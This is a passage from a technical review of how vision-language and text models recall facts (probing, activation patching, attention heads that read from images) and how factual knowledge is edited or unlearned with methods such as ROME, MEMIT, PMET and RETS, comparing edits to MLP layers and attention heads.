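The researchers also trained probes to identify which of 50 kinds of object an image showed. In the LLaVA models, the probes did poorly in early layers and improved sharply in the middle-to-late layers. In Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, they did well in every layer.

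The probes read the average vector over the words of the question, not the vectors at the visual tokens, so they show when information about the object has reached the question. A LLaVA model could have recognised the object earlier, at the visual tokens, and moved the result to the question later.

### Supplying the missing early layers

If the LLaVA models lack early enrichment, providing it should restore some of the lost facts. For each of three LLaVA models, the researchers chose 100 questions that the text model answered correctly and the VLM did not. They saved the outputs of the text model's early MLP layers at the subject's name, then inserted them into the same layers of the VLM.

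Because the VLM has no matching positions for the name, the researchers used gradients to choose where to insert these outputs. This recovered 35% of the lost answers on average, compared with 16% at random positions. Back-patching, which copies vectors at the visual tokens from later layers into earlier ones, recovered 13%.

The later layers of a LLaVA model can therefore still use an enriched subject if they receive one, which suggests that attribute extraction is at least partly intact. But the comparison with random positions is biased toward the chosen ones, because the method picked the position that most increased the score of the text model's answer, which was always correct. The researchers also reported the range of layers that worked best.

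The inserted outputs may also contain the requested fact. If the text model's early layers have already added "Argentina" at "Glacier", inserting their outputs could help regardless of why the VLM failed to retrieve the country. Back-patching tests timing more directly because it gives the VLM only its own later vectors, and it did no better than random insertion. But those vectors may be poor input for the early layers, so this result doesn't refute the timing explanation.

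### Writing the name first

As with two-step questions, a model can avoid the problem by writing out the intermediate answer, here "Perito Moreno Glacier". *Too Late to Recall* reports that asking models to describe the image, identify the subject and then answer improved 13 of the 14 VLMs. Pixtral-12B rose from 36% to 48% and Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 28% to 43%. The text models also improved when they reasoned first, but usually by less.

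The LLaVA models, for which the evidence of late recognition is strongest, benefited less consistently. LLaVA-1.5-13B improved from 28% to 37%, and its gap to the text model fell from 16 points to 8. LLaVA-MORE-8B gained 5 points, but so did its text model. LLaVA-1.5-7B lost a point, which the researchers attribute to less structured responses. These models may be too weak at following the instructions to benefit, so the result is only mild evidence against late recognition. The large gains in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which started with almost no gap, also show that step-by-step answers help for reasons other than timing.

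### When does the model read the image?

To study timing, Cohen and colleagues asked models to name the subject of an image. While the model processed the image, they replaced the vectors at all visual tokens in one layer with those from another image. LLaVA-1.5-7B, which has 32 layers, named the inserted subject when the replacement came before about layer 20 and the original subject when it came later. This switch came at around layer 17 in LLaVA-MORE with SigLIP and around layer 24 with CLIP.

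They also used attention knockout in LLaVA-1.5-7B to stop the question and answer tokens from attending to the visual tokens. Blocking this attention in the last third of the layers had little effect, but blocking it in the whole second half left the model unable to name the subject. Blocking it only in the early layers did some damage, but the model could often still give the right name when this attention began quite late.

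Text models also read the subject late, but by then they have had many layers to add attributes to its representation. Naming the subject of a photo doesn't require those attributes, so the knockout result cannot show whether the visual tokens contain them.

To test how much processing a model needs to recognise a subject, Cohen and colleagues froze the visual tokens' vectors from a chosen layer up to layer 20. When they froze the vectors before the first layer, LLaVA-MORE with SigLIP named almost half of the subjects it normally recognises, and the CLIP version named over 30%. The encoder's output therefore contains enough information to identify these subjects. LLaVA-1.5-7B needed several more layers to reach the same accuracy.

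This gives a way to test the late-recognition explanation. If recall fails because recognition takes too many layers, accuracy should drop less for subjects that a model can identify from early vectors. But early recognition helped little. The drop was 18 points for these subjects in both LLaVA-MORE models, compared with 15 and 17 points for the others. As a share of accuracy from the name, the drop was slightly smaller for the early group (41% compared with 44% in one model, and 44% compared with 50% in the other), because models also know more facts about subjects they recognise easily.

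Cohen and colleagues suggest that the subject's identity is present early but doesn't reach the question in time. This seems more accurate than saying the model recognises the subject late, and it fits the probes, which measured when information reached the question. The visual tokens may also contain enough information to name a subject, but in a form that the early MLP layers can't use to retrieve facts.

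When asked for a subject's spouse or parent, the models often gave the subject's own name, which points to the same part of the process. In Merullo and colleagues' terms, the name had reached the last token, but the model had not applied the relation to it.

Ashok and colleagues found a related pattern in a 7-billion-parameter LLaVA model. They gave it multiple-choice questions and used the logit lens to follow the probability of its eventual answer across layers. That probability began to rise earlier when the model answered correctly than when it failed. A probe on the last token's vector at layer 20 detected failures with 93 to 99% accuracy on the four kinds of image used in the main experiments, but only 64% on a broader set of visual questions. These are correlations, and the probability of a wrong answer may also rise later simply because the model is less certain of it.

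### Evidence for early layers in LLaVA

Basu, Grayson and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Information Storage and Transfer in Multi-modal Large Language Models*, reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. They traced the information LLaVA-7B uses to answer factual questions about images mainly to MLP layers 1 to 4, even earlier than the corresponding layers, 4 to 7, in the text model it is based on.

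Their method changes the question but not the image. In one example, the model is given an image of the Space Needle and the question "Which city is this building located in?", and it answers "Seattle". The researchers then replace "this building" with "Taj Mahal", so the question no longer depends on the image and "Seattle" becomes unlikely. They copy the outputs of a few layers from the original run into the altered one and check whether "Seattle" becomes likely again. Restoring the outputs of early layers at the replaced phrase had the largest effect.

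Restoring the early layers could have a large effect even if they contain no information about the Space Needle, because it removes the Taj Mahal from the question. Later layers then receive the vector for "this building" again and can get the answer from the image, as they normally would. The effect could also mean that the early layers retrieve facts about the Space Needle at the words "this building".

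Cohen and colleagues' image swap supports this second interpretation. When they inserted a different image at any layer up to layer 14, LLaVA-1.5-7B named the inserted subject every time. If the model had relied on identity information that the question tokens picked up in layers 1 to 4, the swap at layer 14 should not have fully changed the answer. They tested only naming, so the model could still use another route to recall facts about the subject.

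Basu and colleagues and *Too Late to Recall* both asked LLaVA models factual questions, so their disagreement more likely comes from their methods than from the kind of question. Basu and colleagues changed which subject the question was about instead of adding noise, because they found that noise on hundreds of visual tokens made it hard to restore the original answer. *Too Late to Recall* added noise to the image, which could have hidden an early site in LLaVA. But it found an early site in Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B with the same procedure, so noise alone probably doesn't explain the result. A clearer test would keep the question fixed, replace the photo of the Space Needle with one of another building, and then restore the early outputs at "this building".

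Basu and colleagues also measured how much one position contributes to another through attention. In the first layer, the phrase "this building" drew mostly on about the last 36 of the 576 visual tokens. In layers 16 and 17, the last token of the prompt drew strongly on that phrase. Image information may therefore reach the last token through the question, which would be an extra step compared with text.

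### Heads that read from visual tokens

Several groups have looked for the attention heads that read from images. Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision*, asked models to draw a box around an object described in the prompt. They scored each head by how much it attended from the model's answer to the visual tokens inside the correct box. In 11 VLMs, switching off the 20 highest-scoring heads, about 2% of the total, reduced accuracy by up to 80 percentage points. The models still produced valid boxes, but in the wrong places. Switching off 20 random heads had little effect.

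The same heads also mattered for questions about colours, counting and spatial relations. In Qwen3-VL-8B, accuracy on questions about objects' attributes fell from 75% to 51%. Heads found in one VLM were usually important in another VLM built on the same text model, even if it had a different vision encoder. This suggests the heads come from the text model, but it doesn't show what they do there.

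A head can attend to the right object without passing on useful information about it, because the attention weights determine where the head reads from and the OV matrix determines what it writes. Park, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Heads That Write, Not Just Point*, measured the two separately. They gave models several photos and a question about the one containing, for example, a zebra. They counted a head as a pointer if it attended most to the correct photo from the word "zebra". The best pointer in each model did this in 87 to 92% of cases, compared with 18% by chance.

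They identified what they call writers by training a small network for each head to pick out the correct photo from the head's output. Only 35 to 47 heads were in both the top 100 pointers and the top 100 writers. Switching off heads in both groups did the most consistent damage. Switching off heads in only one group was harder to distinguish from switching off random heads.

Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, criticise the way researchers choose these heads. They searched for heads in Qwen3-VL-8B using 12 versions of an attention score. When they changed the images used for the search, a median of 84 of the top 100 heads stayed the same. This fell to 55 when they changed the kind of question, and to 49 when they changed which words' attention they measured. Searches on two random halves of the same data shared at least 96 of their top 100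 heads, so chance explains little of this variation.

They then asked multiple-choice questions about what an image showed and blocked each set of heads from reading the image. Blocking heads selected by their attention from the words of the question had a much larger effect than blocking heads selected by their attention from the last token. For each of the two strongest sets, blocking lowered the probability of the correct answer by about 0.12 more than in a control with an unrelated photo. The effect was close to zero for all 250 random sets compared with each of these two, and for the 100 heads that attended most to images overall. How much a head attends to an image is therefore a poor guide to whether it matters for the answer.

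They also tried to steer the answer by forcing heads to attend to a particular part of the image. None of the 12 sets of heads did this better than random heads from the same layers. Individual random sets scored anywhere from −0.34 to 0.84, so comparing a set of heads with a single random one can be very misleading. Earlier studies, including that of Park, Choi and colleagues, had relied on such comparisons. This problem most weakens claims based on steering. The tests that blocked heads confirm that some of the scores used to select heads do find ones the model needs.

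Blocking one of the strongest sets at the words of the question and the answer options had as large an effect as blocking it everywhere. Blocking it only at the last token had no effect. This agrees with Basu and colleagues' suggestion that image information passes through the question first. But the options named the possible objects, so the model could compare each name with the image directly, which it can't do when the question asks for a fact that isn't visible.

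All these experiments test whether a model can find or recognise something in an image. A head could help in such a test by attending to the glacier and passing on its colour, shape or identity, whereas an extraction head would have to write "Argentina". Park, Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their scores mainly show where heads read from, not what they read out. Applying the logit lens separately to what each head takes from the visual tokens and from the question would show whether attention ever extracts a stored fact directly from an image.

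### Recognition in newer models

Most studies of recall exclude subjects that the model can't name, though these cause many of the errors in practice. Min, Kim and colleagues (2026) included them in *Find the Clue, Not the Scene*, which tested four recent VLMs that reason before answering, including Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-12B. On average, the models had mistaken the subject for something else in 76.3% of their wrong answers. When the researchers gave the subject's name instead of the image, the models corrected 84.9% of these errors.

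Recognizing the subject in the image limits these models more than recalling facts about it, at least on this set of 1,257 questions. The models can write down the subject's name while they reason, so late recognition should matter less.

Min and colleagues also inserted information into reasoning that had led to the wrong subject. A distinctive clue, such as the keys that traditionally identify Saint Peter, raised the rate of correct recognition by 13.3 percentage points, while a general description of the image raised it by 2.1 points. They used only questions that the model sometimes answered correctly, so it had the knowledge to recognise the subject but did not always use it.

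For harder facts, though, recognizing the subject is often not enough. *GraphSeer* (2026) reports tests of Qwen3.5-27B on 500 questions from each of two benchmarks. From the photo, the model named the subject for 35% and 47% of the questions but answered only 6% and 11% correctly. Giving it the name raised these scores only to 8% and 14%.

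## Is a fact better edited in the attention heads or in the MLP layers?

If Apple sold Beats Music, the best-supported way to update a model without retraining it would be to edit the MLP layers that look up facts at the subject's name. These edits are more likely to still work when a question is rephrased than edits to other parts of the model, and editing attention weights as well has brought modest gains at most. But MLP edits often change other facts about the same subject, and researchers have hardly tested editing only the attention heads that read out the answer.

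### What an edit at each site should change

The three-stage account predicts that editing the attention heads and editing the MLP layers have different side effects. If an edit makes an early MLP layer add Google instead of Apple at the token "Music", every later head that reads from that token receives the new information. The model should then answer "Google" however someone asks about the owner, including in a multiple-choice question.

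Editing a reading head changes how it transforms any vector it attends to. Suppose an engineer altered a head's OV matrix so that it wrote "Google" wherever it used to write "Apple". The head would then also give the wrong owner for Shazam, which belongs to Apple too. Other heads could still extract "Apple" from the unchanged vector at "Music", so the model might still answer "Apple" to a different question that relies more on those heads.

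The prediction isn't strict, because a head's matrix could respond to a direction that only the enriched vector of Beats Music contains. Such an edit would spare Shazam, but the engineer would have to repeat it in every head that reads the owner. (Scaling a whole head, as in the experiments on contradictory prompts, is cruder because it affects everything the head writes.)

### How researchers score an edit

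Most tests replace a true fact with a false one. In one CounterFact example, the edit moves the headquarters of Gazi University from Ankara to Glasgow. Researchers then measure three things:

- Efficacy is the share of edits after which the new answer is more probable than the old one on the original prompt.
- Generalisation is the same share for paraphrases, such as "Gazi University is headquartered in".
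- Specificity is the share of prompts about similar subjects for which the true answer stays more probable than the new one. For instance, the airline AnadoluJet should still have its headquarters in Ankara.

These scores compare only two answers, so an edit can count as a success even if the model would give neither. The specificity score also misses changes to other facts about Gazi University, because it only tests other subjects. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) defines specificity more strictly, requiring that only the targeted fact change.

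### Rewriting one MLP layer

The usual baseline is Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which Meng and colleagues developed alongside their tracing experiments. It changes the second matrix, $W$, of a single MLP layer. ROME treats the activations of all the layer's neurons together as a key $k$, and the layer's output $Wk$ as the value stored under that key. (Vectors are columns here, so the matrix is on the left.)

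To make Google the owner of Beats Music, ROME first needs a key for the subject. It runs the model on short random texts that end in "Beats Music" and averages the neurons' activations at "Music", which gives $k_*$. It then uses gradient descent to find a value $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Google" when the layer outputs it at "Music". A second term in this optimisation keeps the model's predictions for "Beats Music is a" close to what they were. Finally, ROME updates the matrix:

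$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v_* - W k_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top} k_*}$$

The new matrix is the old one plus a correction. When the key for Beats Music appears, the correction adds the difference between the desired and the current output. The matrix $C$ summarises how the neurons behave on a sample of Wikipedia text, and its inverse makes the correction respond less to patterns that are common in ordinary text. The correction is called "rank-one" because it is the product of one column and one row.

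For $k_*$ the new output is exactly $v_*$. For any other key $k$, the output changes by

$$(v_* - W k_*)\,\frac{k_*^{\top} C^{-1} k}{k_*^{\top} C^{-1} k_*}$$

If the fraction is 0.1 for Shazam, Shazam receives a tenth of the change. One limit of ROME is that it makes the same change whichever attribute the prompt asks for, because a relation that comes after the subject can't affect the key.

On 7,500 CounterFact edits in GPT-2 XL, ROME scored 100% for efficacy, 96.4% for generalisation and 75.4% for specificity, compared with 78.1% specificity for the unedited model. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer also reached 100% efficacy, but only 40.4% specificity. ROME's edits affected free text too. After an edit that moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the model wrote that the tower was across from St. Peter's Basilica. However, the edits work in only one direction, so "The Space Needle is the iconic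 landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need separate edits.

MEMIT, a successor to ROME, spreads its edits over several MLP layers and can insert thousands of facts in one pass, as *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (2026) describes.

After a successful edit, the attention heads seem to work as usual. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) compares each layer's contribution to the answer before and after edits by ROME, MEMIT and two other methods. Middle and late attention layers accounted for most of the shift towards the new answer. The MLP layers promoted the new answer very little in GPT-2 XL and only modestly in Llama 2 7B. ROME and MEMIT don't change attention weights, so we'd expect this result if the unedited heads read the new attribute from the edited subject.

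### Locating a fact doesn't show where to edit it

Meng and colleagues used tracing results averaged over many facts to choose which layer to edit. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether tracing also predicts the best layer for an individual fact. For each of 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completes correctly, they compared the effect of restoring MLP outputs near a given layer with the success of a ROME edit at that layer. They measured success as the fraction of the possible increase in the new answer's probability that the edit achieved.

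The tracing results and editing success were essentially unrelated. At layer 6, the default for GPT-J, their correlation was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%.

ROME scored above 96% on average at every layer tested except the last, which often left little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues reached the same conclusion when they scored edits on paraphrases and similar subjects, when they used GPT-2 XL, and when they edited with MEMIT or constrained fine-tuning, which limits how far each weight can move. They also tried erasing and strengthening facts, tasks where knowing a fact's location might seem more useful. Across all these tasks and methods, tracing explained at most an additional 3.2% of the variation.

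Their explanation is that an edit in one layer can override what other layers add. As they put it, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." The alternative paths that Hochman and colleagues found fit this idea. ROME's procedure also helps explain it, because gradient descent searches for a value strong enough to produce the new answer despite what the other layers contribute. The edited layer therefore need not have held the old fact.

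Hase and colleagues still credit tracing with helping to identify the last subject token as a good position to edit. Their experiments concern the choice among MLP layers and don't compare MLP layers with attention. But by the same argument, a successful edit to an attention head doesn't prove that the head stored the fact.

### Edits that involve attention

Meng and colleagues also tried editing late attention. They fine-tuned the query, key and value weights of all heads in layer 33 of GPT-2 XL, where tracing had shown that attention had a large effect, and limited the change in each weight to 0.001. After they used this method to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, the model completed the original prompt with "Rome", but it still called the tower a symbol of France when asked "What is the Eiffel Tower?" After a ROME edit, it answered "the symbol of Rome".

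The three-stage account predicts this result if the edit changed only how the model reads one prompt. However, ROME and constrained fine-tuning differ in method as well as in where they edit the model. When Meng and colleagues applied constrained fine-tuning to an MLP layer instead, it scored 48.7% on paraphrases, about half of ROME's 96.4%. The poor generalisation could therefore come from the method rather than from editing attention.

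#### Taking attention into account without editing it

*PMET* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023) takes attention into account when calculating an edit but changes only MLP weights. ROME and MEMIT find a single vector that produces the new answer. PMET instead optimises two vectors together, one added to the attention output at the last subject token and the other to the MLP output. It then discards the attention vector and uses the MLP vector to update the MLP weights.

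The researchers did this because they sometimes couldn't find a vector that produced the new answer when they optimised only the MLP output. They left the attention weights unchanged because they believed these hold general patterns for extracting knowledge and only a small amount of knowledge itself. Their evidence was that attention updates at the last token of the prompt keep changing direction throughout GPT-J, while the direction of MLP updates stabilises after layer 15. This is weak evidence about where facts are stored, because a head that retrieved facts stored in its own weights could produce equally varied updates.

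With 10,000 CounterFact edits in GPT-J, PMET scored 92.8% for generalisation and 71.4% for specificity, compared with 88.6% and 73.7% for MEMIT. PMET takes attention into account, but it also divides the update among the layers in a way that makes the total change larger. With MEMIT's even division instead, PMET's generalisation fell to 78.4% and its specificity rose to 77.3%, so taking attention into account isn't the main reason for its better generalisation.

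In a further test, Li and colleagues used the two optimised vectors to update both the matrix that produces the attention layer's output and the MLP weights.

| Edits | Weights changed | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | MLP | 99.8% | 96.1% | 80.1% |
| 1,000 | MLP and attention | 99.8% | 96.8% | 78.9% |
| 5,623 | MLP | 99.7% | 94.5% | 74.2% |
| 5,623 | MLP and attention | 99.6% | 96.0% | 70.8% |
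| 10,000 | MLP | 99.5% | 92.8% | 71.4% |
| 10,000 | MLP and attention | 99.5% | 93.5% | 68.6% |

Generalisation improved slightly, but with 5,623 and 10,000 edits, specificity fell by more than generalisation rose. The researchers suggest that the update also damaged patterns for extracting unrelated facts. This fits the prediction that changing a head affects many subjects, but a larger total change to the model might have the same effect. The updates were calculated at the subject, so they mainly changed what attention writes there, not how late heads at the last token read the answer.

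#### Changing attention and MLP weights together

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Knowledge Updates*, argued that an edit to MLP layers alone leaves remnants of the old fact in attention. In Qwen2.5-7B, tracing showed strong effects of attention at the subject in roughly the first five layers. Their method, IntAttn-Edit, calculates separate updates for the attention output weights in a few early layers and the MLP weights in layers 4 to 8. It then scales the two:

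$$\hat{W}_{\text{MLP}} = W_{\text{MLP}} + (1-\alpha)\,\Delta_{\text{MLP}}, \qquad \hat{W}_{\text{attn}} = W_{\text{attn}} + \alpha\,\Delta_{\text{attn}}$$

Here $\Delta$ is the update and $\alpha$ is attention's share of the total tracing effect. The researchers set $\alpha$ to 0.3 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.1 for Mistral-7B, so they add only a tenth of the calculated attention update to Mistral's weights.

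They tested the method on ZsRE, a question-answering dataset, and on counterfactual statements from Wikidata. The table compares it with MEMIT after 500 simultaneous edits. Portability measures whether the new fact carries over to related questions, and locality measures whether answers to unrelated questions stay the same.

| Model and data | Method | Edit success | Portability | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
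| Qwen2.5-7B, ZsRE | MEMIT | 91.1% | 54.7% | 32.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ZsRE | IntAttn-Edit | 92.1% | 56.3% | 34.4% |
| Mistral-7B, ZsRE | MEMIT | 83.6% | 54.2% | 32.8% |
| Mistral-7B, ZsRE | IntAttn-Edit | 86.2% | 55.4% | 34.4% |
| Mistral-7B, Wikidata | MEMIT | 72.2% | 43.1% | 32.8% |
| Mistral-7B, Wikidata | IntAttn-Edit | 77.8% | 46.0% | 35.9% |

The gains are consistent but mostly small. The largest were in Mistral, the model with the smaller attention update. IntAttn-Edit also applies only part of the MLP update, which might alone explain the better locality.

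Edit success and portability peaked at moderate values of $\alpha$. Giving attention a larger share slightly improved locality and fluency, but made edits less successful and less portable. This suggests that some change to early attention is useful, but that attention can't replace the MLP layers.

These attention layers may help recall without storing facts. In Pythia-2.8b, early heads combine the parts of an athlete's name, so restoring such heads in a tracing experiment would help recall even if they held no facts about the athlete. An edit there could work by slightly changing the name that the MLP layers look up.

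#### Adding a correction to selected heads

*Mass-Editing Memory with Attention in Transformers* (Tamayo, Gonzalez-Agirre and colleagues, 2025) combines MEMIT with changes to individual attention heads. Its method, MEMAT, first inserts facts into the MLP layers. For each head, a small classifier then predicts from the head's output whether a sentence ends with the old answer or the new one. The classifiers for the best heads were right about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. MEMAT adds a learned vector to the output of each of these heads, before the head's output matrix, and leaves the query, key, value and output matrices unchanged.

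The researchers used Aguila-7B, an English and Catalan model, and a version of CounterFact in both languages. They report a 10% gain in the magnitude metrics, which measure the gap between the probabilities of the old and new answers. Gains appeared both within one language and across the two.

The added vector is the same for every prompt, so it can't hold separate facts about 1,000 subjects. It probably makes the model rely more on the facts MEMIT has already inserted. Tamayo and colleagues also conclude that the corrections improve the use of existing knowledge. Under the three-stage account, we would expect a change to a head to affect many subjects at once, though here the effect helps the edits instead of causing side effects.

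### Edits that change other facts about the subject

After ROME edits GPT-2 XL to give Lionel Messi's native language as Chinese, the model also gives his team as Shanghai Shenhua, a Chinese club, instead of FC Barcelona. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Relation Also Knows*, call this over-generalising and attribute it to editing at the subject's name, before the model has processed which relation the prompt is about.

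Their alternative, RETS, uses a similar formula but takes its key from the last relation token, which in their prompts is the last token, where the vector can contain both the subject and the relation. RETS edits a middle-to-late MLP layer, such as layer 36 of the 48 in GPT-2 XL, and changes no attention weights. The researchers chose this depth because the number of possible answers to the relation among the top tokens at the last position rises until about layer 36, then levels off.

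To measure the problem, they added unrelated questions about each edited subject to CounterFact. An edit passes if the original answer to such a question stays more probable than the inserted answer.

| Model | Method | Efficacy | Paraphrases | Other subjects | Other relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 76.0% | 41.1% |
| GPT-2 XL | RETS | 100.0% | 71.5% | 68.6% | 78.5% |
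| GPT-J | ROME | 99.9% | 99.0% | 79.4% | 48.5% |
| GPT-J | RETS | 100.0% | 74.2% | 65.5% | 83.3% |
| Llama 2 7B | ROME | 99.9% | 93.4% | 77.4% | 53.6% |
| Llama 2 7B | RETS | 98.3% | 74.6% | 72.3% | 83.1% |

After a ROME edit in GPT-2 XL, the inserted answer scored higher than the correct one on 59% of unrelated questions about the subject. The test can also miss errors. If an edit changes Messi's language to Chinese, for example, the test compares "FC Barcelona" with "Chinese" on a question about his club, and wouldn't necessarily catch the wrong answer "Shanghai Shenhua". If heads extracted only the kind of attribute a prompt asks for, adding a language to Messi's vector shouldn't affect a question about his club. Such errors therefore suggest that the reading heads are only partly selective, as Chughtai and colleagues argued. But ROME's optimised value may be much stronger than a naturally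 stored attribute, so ordinary recall could be more selective.

RETS changes fewer unrelated facts but scores about 20 points lower on paraphrases and 5 to 14 points lower on other subjects. Its text was also less fluent in both models tested for fluency. A key from the end of the prompt depends on the exact wording, so paraphrases may fail to match it. It also resembles the keys of other subjects in the same kind of sentence. RETS includes a term that protects other subjects, and without it the score on those subjects in GPT-2 XL fell from 68.6% to 35.1%.

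ROME and RETS both edit MLP layers, but ROME edits at the subject and mainly causes unwanted changes to other relations, while RETS edits at the last token and mainly causes unwanted changes to other subjects. The token position of an edit thus seems to matter at least as much as whether it changes an MLP layer or an attention head.

### Lookup layers against components traced from the output

The most consistent comparison is in *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024), which edited facts by fine-tuning different parts of Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B with the same training objective. The main choices of components, including a random selection, also had the same number of trainable parameters.

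One option was to edit the fact-lookup MLP layers. For athletes' sports, these were the layers where a probe's accuracy at identifying the sport rises rapidly. CounterFact has too many different answers to use a probe this way, so the researchers first found the components that directly affect the answer's score, then the MLP layers that contribute most through them. Another option was to use causal tracing or attribution patching to select components by their effect on the model's output. Other options included editing all MLP layers or the whole model.

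In the main sports task, they changed the sport of 16 or 64 athletes. They trained on prompts like those of Nanda and colleagues, then tested the edits in three other ways:

- **Multiple choice.** The model had to pick the athlete's new sport from four options. Accuracy was more than 40% higher after edits to the lookup layers than after any other kind of edit.
- **Relearning.** The researchers retrained the edited model on the original sports of half the athletes and tested it on the other half. This recovered as much as 63% of the supposedly forgotten facts when the edit had targeted components found by causal tracing, but only about 20% when it had targeted the lookup layers.
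- **Probes.** After edits to the traced components, a classifier could still identify nearly all the original sports from vectors in early layers. After edits to the lookup layers, the original sports were much less readable.

On CounterFact, edits to the lookup layers also worked best on paraphrases and multiple choice. The methods didn't differ meaningfully on relearning, because the models recovered almost nothing after any of the edits. In a task that reassigned every player of one sport to golf, most choices of what to edit performed about equally, although editing the lookup layers worked slightly better on multiple choice.

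Guo and colleagues conclude that tracing from the output tends to select extraction components. Editing those components teaches the model to say "baseball" in reply to a familiar prompt, but the athlete's vector still contains "basketball", and another kind of question or a little retraining can bring that answer back. Their second experiment, which learned which weights to switch off instead of fine-tuning them, supports this conclusion. Whether the search was limited to the components chosen by tracing or left unrestricted, it switched off a larger share of the extraction weights than of the lookup weights.

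The results for relearning and multiple choice are the strongest, because neither test resembles the method used to choose the lookup layers. The probe result is less independent, because probes were used to choose those layers for the sports facts.

However, this doesn't compare MLP layers with attention heads, because the extraction components include both. Editing only MLP layers chosen by causal tracing also left many facts recoverable by retraining, and training all MLP layers did worse than training the lookup layers. The lookup layers' advantage seems to come from editing the stage that adds the attribute to the subject, not from editing MLP weights as such. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* that the benefits of restricting unlearning to particular parameters are uncertain, and that researchers hadn't properly tested the trade-off between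 removing a fact and preserving other knowledge.

### Separating the site from the method

None of these studies uses the same method to edit the extraction heads alone and the lookup layers alone. The edit to layer 33 of GPT-2 XL targets late attention, but uses a different method from ROME. In PMET, Li and colleagues keep the method the same, but only add attention weights to an MLP edit. In IntAttn-Edit, Liu and colleagues vary the balance between attention and MLP weights, but the attention weights are in early layers, well before the layers where the answer reaches the last token.

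*Through the Looking Glass* (2026) compares more directly how easily the two kinds of component can be edited. Its simplest edits amplify a single unit, and an edit succeeds if the tokens that unit promotes become more likely. Amplifying a unit in an MLP layer succeeded on nearly every trial at strengths of 2 or more, in every layer through the eighth. Amplifying a channel in an attention head required about eight times the strength and succeeded only in scattered layers.

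Installing a new behaviour in attention was harder still. If a head gives "Music" 30% of its attention, for example, only 30% of a change to the value vector there reaches the last token. Edits worked better when they also changed the query and key weights so that the head attended to the right place. Results from editing only the value and output weights may therefore understate how well attention can be edited.

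These edits change what a component promotes, a simpler task than replacing one fact about one subject. A fair test for facts would edit the extraction heads' query, key, value and output weights together, and edit the same number of weights in the lookup layers with the same training objective. It would then check both edits on paraphrases, other subjects and other relations. Athletes' sports would be a practical first case because Nanda and colleagues have already identified both the lookup layers and the main reading heads in Pythia-2.8b.
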